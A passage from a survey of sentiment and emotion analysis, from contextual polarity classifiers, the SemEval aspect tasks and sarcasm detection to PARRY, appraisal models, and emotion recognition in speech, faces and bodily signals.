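Wilson and her colleagues used a dictionary of more than 8,000 words, partly from the General Inquirer. They first tested it alone by giving every occurrence of a word its dictionary polarity, which was right only 48% of the time. Of the 3,761 occurrences, 61% were neutral in context, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate. Mistaking a neutral use for an opinion caused 76% of the errors, while confusing positive with negative caused only 11%. Rules for negation, which earlier programs had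 relied on, could therefore correct only a small share of the errors.

For this reason, Wilson and colleagues built two classifiers and applied them in turn. Both used boosting, a method that combines many simple rules learned from labelled examples.

A neutral filter classifies whether an occurrence of a word expresses any sentiment. Its 28 inputs include the word and its neighbours, the number of opinion words in the surrounding sentences, and the word's grammatical role. Grammatical role helps because "polluters" is more likely to be an accusation in "they are polluters" than when it is the subject of a sentence.

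A polarity classifier then labels the occurrences that the filter lets through as positive, negative, both or neutral. It has ten inputs, which record:

- the word and its dictionary polarity
- whether a negative applies to the word or to the subject of its clause, ignoring phrases such as "not only"
- the polarity of words linked to it by grammar or by a conjunction
- nearby words that change polarity, such as "little" in "little threat", "lack" in "lack of understanding" and "abate" in "abate the damage"

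The neutral filter was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a classifier that used only the word and its dictionary polarity. It sent 5,671 of the 19,506 occurrences to the polarity classifier, which labelled 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 63.0% for the simpler version. Both improvements are statistically significant but small. The published figures imply that the two classifiers together labelled about 74% of all occurrences correctly, whereas always answering "neutral" would have been right about 63% of the time.

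Most of the remaining errors came from the filter, which wrongly discarded 43% of the words that expressed sentiment, so those words never reached the polarity classifier.

### One restaurant review, aspect by aspect

By 2014 researchers had a shared test for opinions about aspects. Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 4*, describe a competition that used reviews of restaurants and laptops and attracted 32 teams. In the 2015 and 2016 competitions, a system had to find each opinion's category, the words that name its target, and its polarity. Take this invented review:

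"Our waiter was friendly, but the onion soup was cold. Overpriced, too."

A typical system of the period would process it roughly as follows:

1. **Targets.** A conditional random field, a classifier that labels all the words of a sentence together, marks each word as the beginning of a target, the continuation of one, or neither. It marks "waiter" as one target and "onion soup" as another. Its inputs include parts of speech and groups of similar words from unlabelled reviews, so it can recognise a dish that was missing from its training data.
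2. **Categories.** Another classifier estimates the probability that a sentence discusses each item on a fixed list, such as service or the quality of the food, and keeps those above a threshold. "Overpriced" indicates a category, the restaurant's prices, although no noun in the sentence names it.
3. **Polarity.** A further classifier, often an SVM, judges each aspect separately. It uses nearby words, grammatical links and sentiment dictionaries, so "friendly" counts for the waiter and "cold" for the soup.

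| Category | Target | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Service: general | waiter | positive |
| Food: quality | onion soup | negative |
| Restaurant: prices | none named | negative |

"Cold" is a criticism of soup but may be praise for beer, so a general sentiment dictionary is of limited use. One of the two teams that judged polarity best in 2014 edited existing dictionaries by hand, adding words such as "mouthwatering". The other, NRC-Canada, built dictionaries from Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon laptop reviews.

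Interpreting other sentences requires knowledge that no dictionary contains. *SemEval-2015 Task 12* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "The food was delicious but do not come here on an empty stomach." The correct answer is a positive opinion of the food's quality and a negative one of the portions, although the customer never mentions portions.

Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 5*, extended the competition to eight languages. These are the best scores for English restaurant reviews in each year:

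| Task | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (F1) | 0.886 | 0.627 | 0.730 |
| Target (F1) | 0.840 | 0.701 | 0.723 |
| Category and target together (F1) | – | 0.429 | 0.526 |
| Polarity of each category (accuracy) | 82.9% | 78.7% | 88.1% |

The fall in scores after 2014 does not mean that systems got worse, because the task changed to use more categories. In 2014 there were only five, including food and service. From 2015 each category combined a thing with one of its attributes, such as the price of drinks, which made twelve categories for restaurants and more than 80 for laptops. The best category score for laptops in 2016 was 0.519.

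Some of the rise in polarity accuracy between 2015 and 2016 also came from the data. The organisers' simple SVM, which used single words and the category as features, improved from 63.6% to 76.5%. The winner's lead over it shrank from about 15 percentage points to 12.

Polarity scores are also higher than they would be in use, because the organisers gave every system the correct aspects before asking for polarity. A real system has to find the aspects first, so errors from both steps add up. People identified opinions much more reliably than systems did. Four annotators who labelled the same 134 Spanish sentences agreed on complete opinions (category, target and polarity) with an F1 of 0.80, while the best Spanish system of 2016 reached 0.412 on category and target alone.

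Polarity was easier to transfer to a new subject. In 2015 the organisers included hotel reviews but provided no hotel examples for training. A classifier developed for restaurants labelled 85.8% of the opinions correctly, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "positive". Reviews of hotels and restaurants share many words of praise and complaint, so this was a smaller change than from books to kitchen appliances.

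### Sarcasm

All these systems rely on writers meaning what they say. Someone who writes "I love waiting two hours for a cold soup" names a target and uses a positive verb, but is complaining. Mohammad lists sarcasm among the creative uses of language that are difficult for programs.

To detect sarcasm, researchers gave classifiers clues such as signs of exaggeration, including strong adverbs, capitals, repeated punctuation and interjections like "oh" and "wow". Another clue is a contrast between positive words and an unpleasant situation. In 2013 Ellen Riloff and colleagues at the University of Utah had a program learn such contrasts from tweets. It started with the word "love" and collected phrases that followed it in sarcastic tweets, such as "being ignored". Combined with an SVM, the method reached an F1 of 0.51 on hand-labelled tweets.

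Labelling sarcasm by hand is slow, so most researchers used #sarcasm and similar hashtags as labels, much as others had used emoticons. Scores varied widely:

- In 2011 Roberto González-Ibáñez and colleagues reached about 65% accuracy on sets with equal numbers of sarcastic and other tweets. Human judges did about as badly on a sample.
- In 2015 David Bamman and Noah Smith reached 75% with the words of the tweet, and 85% when they added information about the writer, the writer's earlier tweets and the audience.
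- In a 2018 SemEval competition on irony, for which people had checked the labels by hand, the best F1 was 0.71.

Bamman and Smith's result suggests that much of the evidence for sarcasm is outside the sentence. For example, a reader who knows that the writer hates football will read "can't wait for the match" as sarcastic.

Hashtag labels can make these scores look better than they are. People who add #sarcasm may favour certain topics, phrases and other hashtags, and a classifier can learn these habits instead of sarcasm itself. The labels also miss sarcasm from writers who saw no need for a hashtag, which may include the subtlest cases. When Riloff's team hid the hashtags, annotators judged fewer than half of the tagged tweets to be sarcastic from the text alone.

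Test sets with equal numbers of sarcastic and ordinary posts also overstate the precision and F1 a classifier would have on most real collections, where sarcasm is much rarer. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 75% of sarcastic posts and 75% of ordinary ones. On a set of 1,000 of each, its precision and F1 are both 0.75. If only 100 of 2,000 posts are sarcastic, the same classifier finds 75 of them but also flags 475 ordinary posts, so its precision falls to 75 / 550 ≈ 0.14 and its F1 to 0.23.

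### CheckList and the negation tests

Commercial products could misclassify even sincere sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time instead of measuring its average accuracy. To test negation, a tester writes a template such as "I [negative] [positive verb] the [thing]" and lists words for each gap. A program combines them into many sentences, such as "I didn't love the food", and counts how often the software gives the wrong polarity.

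Another type of test changes a detail that should not matter. In an example on a UC Irvine page, replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" changed the predicted sentiment of a tweet thanking an airline for a different flight to Chicago. Adding a random web link or Twitter handle changed about one in four predictions by Amazon's service, according to Slashdot's *AI Researchers Create Testing Tool To Find Bugs in NLP*.

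The services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft nearly always failed when the negative came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." VADER would also get this example wrong, because the negative comes after "awful". The three services did as badly when neutral words separated the negative from the emotional word. They also had trouble with "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" and "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No."

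A failure rate near 100% applies only to sentences of that kind, and the tests do not measure how often customers write them. If such sentences make up 1% of a collection of reviews, a service can misread all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. This may be why ordinary testing had missed the errors. Ribeiro and colleagues gave CheckList to a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model, and the team found new bugs even though it had already tested the model extensively.

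## Naming emotions and inferring them from situations

A customer message labelled negative may express anger, worry or disappointment, and each may call for a different reply. To identify specific emotions, some researchers wrote rules about how people react to situations, such as a threat or a loss of money. Others trained classifiers on texts that annotators had labelled with emotions.

### PARRY, a simulated patient

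In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, describe the patient as a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker over a bet and fears that gangsters will take revenge. PARRY kept track of his state with three numbers, called fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. It handled each message roughly as follows:

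1. The program searches the message for words and phrases that could be hostile. These include insults, mentions of the Mafia, and remarks about subjects that upset the patient, such as his family, religion or appearance.
2. A physical threat, such as "we will give you electric shock", raises fear. An attempt to humiliate or control the patient, such as "You belong in a hospital", raises anger. Mistrust rises with either.
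3. If the message is friendly or neutral, all three numbers fall.
4. The program chooses a reply, usually from a prepared list. When fear is high, it answers questions with suspicious questions or ends the interview. When only anger is high, it attacks the interviewer. Otherwise it tries to give an ordinary answer.

Each rise in fear or anger is a fraction, *r*, of the distance left to the top of the scale:

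new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

If an insult has an *r* of 0.3 (an invented value), the first insult raises anger from 0 to 6. Anger falls by 1 after each harmless message, so two of them lower it to 4, and a second insult then raises it to 4 + 0.3 × 16 = 8.8. Fear falls more slowly, by 0.3 per message, and mistrust by only 0.05. The minimum for mistrust also rises whenever fear or anger does, so any fright or insult leaves the patient more mistrustful at the end of the interview.

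The effect of a message could therefore depend on what came before it. A compliment normally lowered all three numbers, but it raised anger when mistrust was high, as if the patient suspected flattery.

PARRY could interpret very little English and relied on keywords. When it did not recognise a question, it often returned to the subject of gangsters, which suited a character with a fixed obsession. But three clinicians who interviewed early versions diagnosed brain damage because so many of the answers were irrelevant.

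### PARRY's tests with psychiatrists

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each interview a real paranoid patient and PARRY, a program that simulated one. The psychiatrists did not know that one of the two was a program, and a researcher corrected the spelling in their messages before PARRY received them. The psychiatrists rated how paranoid each interviewee seemed from 0 to 9, and another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts.

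The researchers used two versions of PARRY. In the strong version, fear and anger rose quickly and the patient had delusions about the Mafia. In the weak version, they rose slowly and the patient was merely suspicious.

| Version | Program rated more paranoid | Tied | Real patient rated more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

When the psychiatrists rated a third group of transcripts, from patients who were not paranoid, almost every rating was 0, so they were not simply calling every teletyped interview paranoid. The researchers could evidently control how paranoid PARRY seemed. But the two versions differed in both emotional settings and delusions, so the ratings do not show how much the settings contributed.

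In the better-known test, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …?*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and told them that one interview in each pair was with a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly, about what guessing would produce. Among computer scientists, who might have been better at spotting a program, 32 of 67 were right.

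These judges could only read the interviews, and the interviewers had asked nothing designed to expose the program because they had not known about it. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail a test if the judges knew about it and could ask their own questions.

Both tests measured how well PARRY imitated a patient, not how well it recognised anyone's emotions. Its three numbers described the simulated patient rather than the interviewer. Still, its rules linked a remark to a likely reaction even when the remark contained no emotion word. For example, "electric shock" raised fear because Colby and his colleagues had classed it as a threat.

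### The appraisal model of Ortony, Clore and Collins

PARRY's rules covered one imaginary man. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a general account, *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. Theirs is an appraisal theory, in which people judge events by their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their tastes. Combining these judgements gives 22 types of emotion:

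| What the person is reacting to | Pleased or approving | Displeased or disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| An event that affects their own goals | joy | distress |
| An event that may happen | hope | fear |
| An expected event that happens | satisfaction | fears confirmed |
| An expected event that does not happen | relief | disappointment |
| Something good for another person | happy for them | resentment |
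| Something bad for another person | gloating | sorry for them |
| Their own action | pride | shame |
| Another person's action | admiration | reproach |
| An object | liking | disliking |
| Their own action and its effect on their goals | gratification | remorse |
| Another person's action and its effect on their goals | gratitude | anger |

Each name stands for a family of emotions. Annoyance and rage both belong to the anger family because both are reactions to someone else's blameworthy action and its unwelcome result. The model also includes the feeling that one's fears have come true, for which English has no single word.

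A list of basic emotions, such as Ekman's six, provides the labels a system can choose from. The appraisal model also gives the conditions that produce each emotion, and a programmer can turn these into rules.

### One speeding ticket in the Affective Reasoner

Clark Elliott's doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, *The Affective Reasoner* (1992), describes a simulation of taxi drivers in Chicago, with 24 types of emotion after the addition of love and hate. The program gives each driver a set of goals, principles and tastes. When something happens, it compares the event with each driver's set and records the result in nine fields, including whether the event is desirable and who is responsible.

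In one of Elliott's examples, a driver called Tom gets a speeding ticket:

1. One of Tom's goals is to get through the day without a ticket. The event blocks that goal, so the program marks it as undesirable for Tom. On its own, this would produce distress.
2. Tom also has a principle that the police should not stop a driver who is going no faster than everyone else. The program marks the policeman's action as blameworthy, which on its own would produce reproach.
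3. The same event has led to both distress and reproach, so the program replaces them with anger at the policeman.
4. Harry, another driver, sees what happened. He has no goal concerning Tom's tickets, but the program has a record that the two are friends and that Tom did not want a ticket. Harry therefore feels sorry for Tom.

Changing one fact changes the emotion. If Tom blamed himself for speeding, the rules would give remorse instead of anger. Harry would gloat if he were Tom's enemy.

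To turn the theory into a program, Elliott had to settle questions that a psychologist could leave open. One was whether an angry person still feels distress. Elliott had the program remove the distress, and called this decision arbitrary.

The simulated drivers could also infer emotions from behaviour. In another example, Tom picks up a shabby passenger, flushes, stutters and claims to be short of petrol. Harry's records include an earlier case in which someone flushed and stuttered from fear. The program searches for a goal that would explain fear and infers that Tom is afraid of being robbed. Harry later assumes that a third driver, Dick, has the same fear and offers to take a similar passenger for him. Dick refuses, so the program corrects Harry's record of Dick.

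This is a sophisticated kind of inference, but the program performed it in a world where Elliott had defined everything that could happen, with about 45 sets of events and 150 ways of interpreting them. The Affective Reasoner could not read text, and it had no common sense to connect an event to a goal. For example, it could link an open screen door in summer to the annoyance of someone who hates insects only if a researcher had already recorded that the open door blocked a goal of avoiding insects.

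### Emotion from everyday facts

A program that reads ordinary text needs many such connections, and writing them by hand would take far too long. Liu, Lieberman and Selker, in *A Model of Textual Affect Sensing using Real-World Knowledge* (2003), took them from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of about 400,000 facts written as simple English sentences. About 10% of these facts concerned emotions, for example that some people find ghosts scary or that a rollercoaster ride may cause excitement.

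The program begins with a list of emotion words, each assigned to one or more of Ekman's six emotions. It then goes through the facts three times and passes scores from words that have them to other concepts in the same sentence, reducing the scores each time. In an example that halves them, the scores spread like this:

| Fact | Concept that receives a score | Happiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
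| Exciting things are happy and surprising | exciting | 1 | 1 |
| Rollercoasters are exciting | rollercoaster | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amusement parks have rollercoasters | amusement park | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A sentence about an amusement park can now score as happy even if it contains no emotion word. The emotion words work like seed words, but their scores spread through statements about the world rather than through words that occur near each other.

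The program also stores whole events, so "getting into a car accident" has its own fear score. Separate rules combine positive and negative parts. They label "I wrecked my car" negative because a harmful verb applies to something valuable. A last stage compares neighbouring sentences. If someone describes a car crash and then writes that they were not hurt, the program changes the second label from happiness to relief because happiness has followed fear. Relief is not one of Ekman's six emotions, and the program could detect it only from the sequence.

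Passing scores between concepts can also produce errors. If one fact links funerals to sadness and another states that people bring flowers to funerals, the program may rate flowers as slightly sad. The scores also don't account for whose goals an event affects. A car crash frightens the driver but may benefit the owner of a repair shop, and Elliott's rules could distinguish between the two.

To test the program, Liu and colleagues put it into an email editor called EmpathyBuddy, which showed a cartoon face that changed as the user typed. Twenty people each wrote short emails about something they had recently done, using three versions of the editor in random order. One version had a neutral face, one showed a random face after each sentence, and one used the program.

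Users rated the version with the program as the most intelligent of the three and were eager to adopt it. Its faces must have matched the text well enough for people to prefer them to random ones. However, users found the random faces slightly more entertaining, and more users than expected would have adopted that version too, because they were bored with ordinary email.

The study does not show how often the program identified the right emotion. Nobody labelled the sentences, so its answers could not be checked. A face that could only distinguish good news from bad might also have seemed intelligent. Liu and colleagues left measuring precision and recall to future work.

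### Six emotions in news headlines

*SemEval-2007 Task 14* (Strapparava and Mihalcea, 2007) describes Affective Text, a competition that gave researchers a shared test using headlines from newspapers and news websites. Six annotators rated 1,000 headlines for each of Ekman's emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for valence from −100 to 100. They considered emotional words and phrases as well as the overall feeling a headline evoked, so the labels describe readers' emotions more than writers'.

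The organisers supplied 250 labelled headlines for development but no proper training set, because they wanted teams to study the emotional meaning of words instead of simply training classifiers. Three systems predicted emotions:

- **UPAR7** used rules. It gave each word a score for each emotion from existing dictionaries, then used a grammatical analysis to find the main subject of the headline and gave that word extra weight. Other rules dealt with negation and with contrasts between good and bad, which can indicate surprise.
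- **SWAT** was a classifier that used single words. Its team labelled another 1,000 headlines to train it.
- **UA** used pointwise mutual information, the measure with which Turney had compared phrases to "excellent" and "poor". It counted how often search engines found the words of a headline on the same pages as the name of an emotion.

The table gives the correlation between each system's scores and the annotators' average. The first column shows how well a single annotator's ratings matched the average of the other five.

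| | One annotator | UPAR7 | SWAT | UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Disgust | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fear | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Sadness | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Annotators agreed less on each of the six emotions than on valence, where their correlation was 0.78. But this disagreement does not fully explain the systems' low scores. Averaged over the emotions, the correlation was 0.54 for an annotator and only 0.28 for UPAR7, the best system.

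Systems scored worse when they had to decide whether an emotion was present, which the organisers defined as a rating of 50 or more. The highest F1 for any emotion was 0.30, for UPAR7 on sadness. None of the systems identified any of the headlines that conveyed disgust, yet their accuracy on disgust was between 95% and 97% because such headlines were rare.

UPAR7 had the best correlation for anger but found fewer than 2% of the angry headlines. It probably ranked the headlines reasonably well but rarely scored any as high as 50.

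The rules beat SWAT, the trained classifier, on four of the six emotions. SWAT had only about 1,250 labelled headlines to learn from, with few examples of each emotion, so the result does not show how well classifiers could do with plenty of data.

Smith and Lee soon combined the two approaches in *A CCG-based Approach to Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*. They took from Ortony, Clore and Collins the principle that every emotion is a positive or negative reaction, and added an emotion dictionary and a grammatical analysis of how words such as "not" change the feeling of a phrase. They tested the result on the competition's headlines.

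### Intensity in tweets and 27 emotions on Reddit

Larger labelled datasets made emotion classifiers more practical. In SemEval-2018 Affect in Tweets, teams predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness in English, Arabic and Spanish tweets, or identified which of eleven emotions applied to each tweet.

Asking people to rate a tweet's anger from 0 to 100 produces inconsistent results, because one person's 60 may be another's 80. The organisers used best–worst scaling instead. An annotator sees four tweets and chooses the angriest and the least angry. If these are A and D, the two choices give five of the six possible comparisons: A is angrier than B, C and D, and B and C are angrier than D. A tweet's score is the share of times it was chosen as the angriest minus the share of times it was chosen as the least angry. Annotators don't have to interpret a numerical scale, and Mohammad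 reports that the method has given more consistent annotations.

Mohammad also notes that the top systems in 2018, like those in 2013, used large sentiment dictionaries. Some of the 2018 systems added features from neural networks trained to predict emojis.

GoEmotions, from 2020, extended the range of labels. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes it as the largest collection of English texts manually labelled with such specific emotions. The dataset contains 58,009 Reddit comments, which 82 people labelled using 27 emotions and "neutral". Three or five people judged each comment. Twelve of the emotions are positive, eleven are negative and four can be either.

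For their own study, Choi and Weber kept the comments that had a single label chosen by at least two people, about 83% of the total. This is a lenient measure of agreement, since up to five people judged each comment.

Programs have difficulty choosing from a long list of labels. Choi and Weber gave two small language models the comments and the list of emotions, without any training on the task. Gemma-2-9B, from 2024, chose the right label about 19% of the time, and Mistral-7B, from 2023, about 14%. Both did better than random guessing, which would be right less than 4% of the time with 28 labels. But both models are far smaller than the leading LLMs, so the results are little evidence of what those can do.

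### Reasons, coverage and emotion words

Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that her husband has just filed for divorce and wants custody of the children. The sentence contains no emotion word, so a program that looks only for words such as "sad" or "furious" would find nothing.

The appraisal rules would label the writer's emotion as fear because she may lose her children, an unwelcome event that has not happened yet. If she blames her husband for filing, they would also label it as anger. A researcher could inspect each step and, on learning that she had wanted a divorce, change the goal and get a different answer. But someone would first have to translate the sentence into goals, events and the people responsible.

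A classifier learns to link words directly to emotion labels. If enough sad examples in its training data mention divorce, it will label a sentence about divorce as sad, and it will also assign some label to any other sentence. The weights of a simple classifier show which words produced the label, but not who has lost what. The classifier would probably also label a lawyer's remark that divorce cases are good for business as sad.

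Liu and colleagues built a program that could read any sentence and let a user trace the facts behind a label. Its explanations were less detailed than Elliott's, however, because they only linked situations with emotions and did not include the writer's goals.

The claim that earlier systems could only match emotion words is therefore false. It has also circulated since well before LLMs. In 2003 Liu and colleagues described the Affective Reasoner as a program that watches for 198 emotion words, which does not fit the simulation in Elliott's thesis. Elliott also lists several earlier programs that reasoned about the emotions or moral judgements in stories:

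- BORIS, by Michael Dyer, used characters' goals and relationships to work out their feelings.
- AMAL, by Paul O'Rorke, constructed explanations for emotional episodes like those in students' diaries.
- THUNDER, by John Reeves, handled a story about hunters who tie dynamite to a rabbit for fun, only for the rabbit to hide under their car. To see the irony, a program has to recognise that the hunters' cruelty was wrong and that they deserved to lose the car.

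The programs that reasoned most deeply worked on situations or stories for which their developers had prepared the necessary knowledge. Programs that accepted any text depended much more on words, though these were not always names of emotions. For example, Liu and colleagues' program could score a sentence that contained no emotion words, but every score it used came originally from a list of emotion words.

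Systems were also specialised. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained for sentiment could not handle humour, and vice versa.

It is harder to tell how well the early programs inferred emotions from situations alone. The 2007 headlines included words that name a feeling, such as "fear", and words that only suggest one, such as "ghost". Strapparava and Mihalcea reported a single score for all the headlines, so a system that recognised only the words that name feelings could still have earned some credit.

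## Detecting emotion in voice, face and body

A transcript does not record a speaker's tone or expression, which can make the same words friendly or hostile. In the 1990s researchers began training classifiers on recordings of voices, faces and bodily signals. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the field in her 1995 report *Affective Computing* and wrote a book with the same title in 1997. The term covers computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotions.

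Picard argued from studies of the brain that emotion is essential to human thought and perception. She reasoned that computers that could recognise emotion should be better at helping people, and that computers with something like emotions of their own might make better decisions. Picard (2010) later recalled reading a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes, whose "sentograph" measured small changes in the pressure of a finger on a fixed button. The patterns differed between joy, sadness, anger and other feelings.

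### Pitch and timing in acted speech

Early research on voices concentrated on pitch, loudness and timing. Dellaert, Polzin and Waibel (1996), in *Recognizing Emotion in Speech*, used only pitch and the timing that can be worked out from it. Five speakers read 50 short sentences in a happy, sad, angry, fearful and normal voice. The program then classified the four emotions as follows:

1. It tracks the pitch of the voice through each utterance and fits a smooth curve to it.
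2. It calculates 17 numbers from the curve. These include the highest, lowest and median pitch, how steeply the pitch rises and falls, the speaking rate, and the average gap between voiced sounds.
3. It rescales the numbers so that each varies by a similar amount.
4. It finds the 11 labelled utterances with the most similar numbers and chooses the most common emotion among them. This method is called *k*-nearest neighbours.

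The program was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 75% for guessing among four emotions. Some of the 17 numbers were unhelpful and could make two utterances look different when they expressed the same emotion. Dellaert and colleagues therefore built 136 small classifiers, one for each possible pair of numbers, and had the 15 that worked best together vote. This reduced the error rate to 20.5%.

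For comparison, a single listener heard one speaker's recordings and misidentified the emotion in 18% of them. The listener recognised 48 of 50 angry utterances but only 32 of 50 fearful ones.

The program's result was probably too favourable. Dellaert and colleagues chose the 15 classifiers by their performance on the same recordings they used to report the error, and they acknowledged that the method needed testing on new data. They also trained the program on other recordings of the same speaker, so they did not test it on an unfamiliar voice.

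### Children talking to a robot dog

People who act out an emotion on request tend to make it obvious. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) describes the first public competition in recognising emotion from speech, which used spontaneous speech instead. The recordings were of 51 German-speaking children, aged 10 to 13, giving commands to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The children thought Aibo was responding to them, but a hidden operator was taking it through a fixed series of actions, some of them disobedient.

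Five linguistics students labelled every word. A majority of them labelled 39,169 of the 48,401 words neutral, 101 joyful, 84 angry and none surprised, and there was no majority for 4,707. The organisers divided the recordings into 18,216 short chunks and set two tasks. One was to separate negative chunks from all others. The other was to classify each chunk as anger, emphasis, neutral speech, positive feeling or a category for everything else. Systems were trained on recordings of children at one school and tested on recordings of children at another.

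The organisers supplied 384 features for each chunk. They began with 16 measurements, taken repeatedly as the child spoke: pitch, energy (roughly, loudness), how often the sound wave crosses zero, how clear or noisy the voice is, and 12 numbers that describe the balance of low and high frequencies. They added the rate at which each measurement changes, making 32 series. They then calculated 12 statistics for each series, such as its mean, maximum and slope, giving 32 × 12 = 384 features.

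A system that always chose the most common class would have been right for 70.1% of the chunks in the two-class task and 65.1% in the five-class task. The organisers therefore ranked systems by their average recall across the classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. By this measure, guessing scores 50% in the two-class task and 20% in the five-class task.

In *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2009 challenge's tasks with 43 models representing methods from 2009 to 2023, including some networks pretrained on large collections of speech.

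| System | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Organisers' SVM, 2009 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| Best entries, 2009 | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| Best entries combined, 2009 | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Best newer models, 2024 | 71.7% | 45.4% |

The newer models were only slightly better, and the comparison was biased in their favour. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues picked the best of many settings by looking at the test results, while each team in 2009 had only 25 attempts. In a first round, which used the same settings for every model, a model's publication year had almost no relation to its score, although those settings suited some models badly. The best model on five classes was a small version of Whisper, a speech-to-text network whose training included German. It may have done well partly because it could recognise some of the words.

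The scores are far below the 79.5% that Dellaert and colleagues reported, but their task used four acted emotions and familiar voices. In earlier experiments with the spontaneous speech in the Aibo recordings, average recall on four classes was above 65% when researchers kept only material on which most of the labellers agreed, and close to 80% when they kept only the clearest examples. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from speech whose emotion is faint or ambiguous, and a program in everyday use cannot leave that speech out.

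The ambiguity also limits how much better models can get. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that models tended to disagree on the same chunks as the labellers, with a rank correlation of 0.33 for two classes and 0.20 for five. These correlations are modest, so disagreement between people explains only part of the difficulty.

### Facial movements as numbered units

Research on faces had an advantage because psychologists had already developed a detailed notation for facial movements. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978. It divides visible movements into numbered action units, each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Unit 1, for example, is raising the inner ends of the eyebrows, and unit 12 is pulling up the corners of the lips.

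FACS itself only describes movements. A separate set of predictions, which follows Ekman's theory of basic emotions, links combinations of units to feelings:

| Emotion | Predicted movements | Action units |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | brows lowered, upper eyelids raised, eyelids and lips tightened | 4, 5, 7, 23 |
| Disgust | upper lip raised | 10 |
| Fear | brows and upper eyelids raised, or upper eyelids raised and lips stretched | 1, 2, 5 or 5, 20 |
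| Happiness | cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up | 6, 12 |
| Sadness | inner brows raised, brows drawn down, lip corners lowered, with a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin | 1, 4, 11, 15 or 1, 4, 15, 17 |
| Surprise | brows and upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped | 1, 2, 5, 26 |

People need many weeks of training to code these units reliably, and they work through a video frame by frame. A typical program finds the face in an image, locates points such as the corners of the mouth, and measures skin folds and the distances between the points. A classifier then decides which units are present. To name an emotion, the program also needs either a table like the one above or a classifier trained on faces with emotion labels. Some systems skip the action units and learn emotion labels directly from images.

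*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) summarises how well programs could detect facial action units. On well-lit, posed faces seen from the front, the best programs agreed with expert coders about 99% of the time when the training and test images came from the same database, and about 90% when they came from different ones. Everyday photographs were much harder. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms trained on a million such photographs had accuracy below 83% and F1 scores below 0.65.

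These figures concern only movements. A program could detect every raised eyebrow correctly and still misidentify the person's emotion if the table linking movements to emotions is wrong.

### Eight emotions in one person's body

Bodily signals are harder to fake than a smile, and a sensor can record them when a person is silent and still. In *Digital Processing of Affective Signals*, Healey and Picard (1998) measured skin conductivity, which rises with sweating, along with blood volume pressure, breathing and the electrical activity of a muscle. In *Affective Pattern Classification*, Vyzas and Picard (1998) calculated 24 features per recording, six from each of four signals.

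They compared three ways of classifying these numbers. The first added and removed features to find the set that worked best with *k*-nearest neighbours. The second, Fisher projection, combined the features into a few new ones, chosen so that recordings of the same emotion lie close together and those of different emotions far apart. The third used the search from the first method to select features for the projection.

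The best-known study of this kind is *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (Picard, Vyzas and Healey, 2001). Every day for several weeks, one person tried to feel each of eight emotional states, including anger, grief, joy, reverence and a neutral state. A hybrid method identified 81% of them correctly, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

The repeated recordings showed that different emotions on the same day tended to produce more similar readings than the same emotion on different days. A classifier trained on Monday's readings could therefore mistake generally higher readings on Tuesday for a change of emotion. Picard and colleagues added features that corrected for these daily differences.

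The study shows that bodily signals can distinguish emotions that one person deliberately brings about in themselves, but not that the same patterns occur in other people or when emotions arise unexpectedly. Healey (2000), in *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, went on to record people in daily life and while driving.

Later evidence suggests that a classifier trained on one person would often fail on another. Statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments, cited by Barrett and colleagues, found no reliable bodily pattern for any emotion. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises during other emotions. One person may still react fairly consistently, which would explain why Picard and colleagues got such a good result.

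### Whether facial movements reveal feelings

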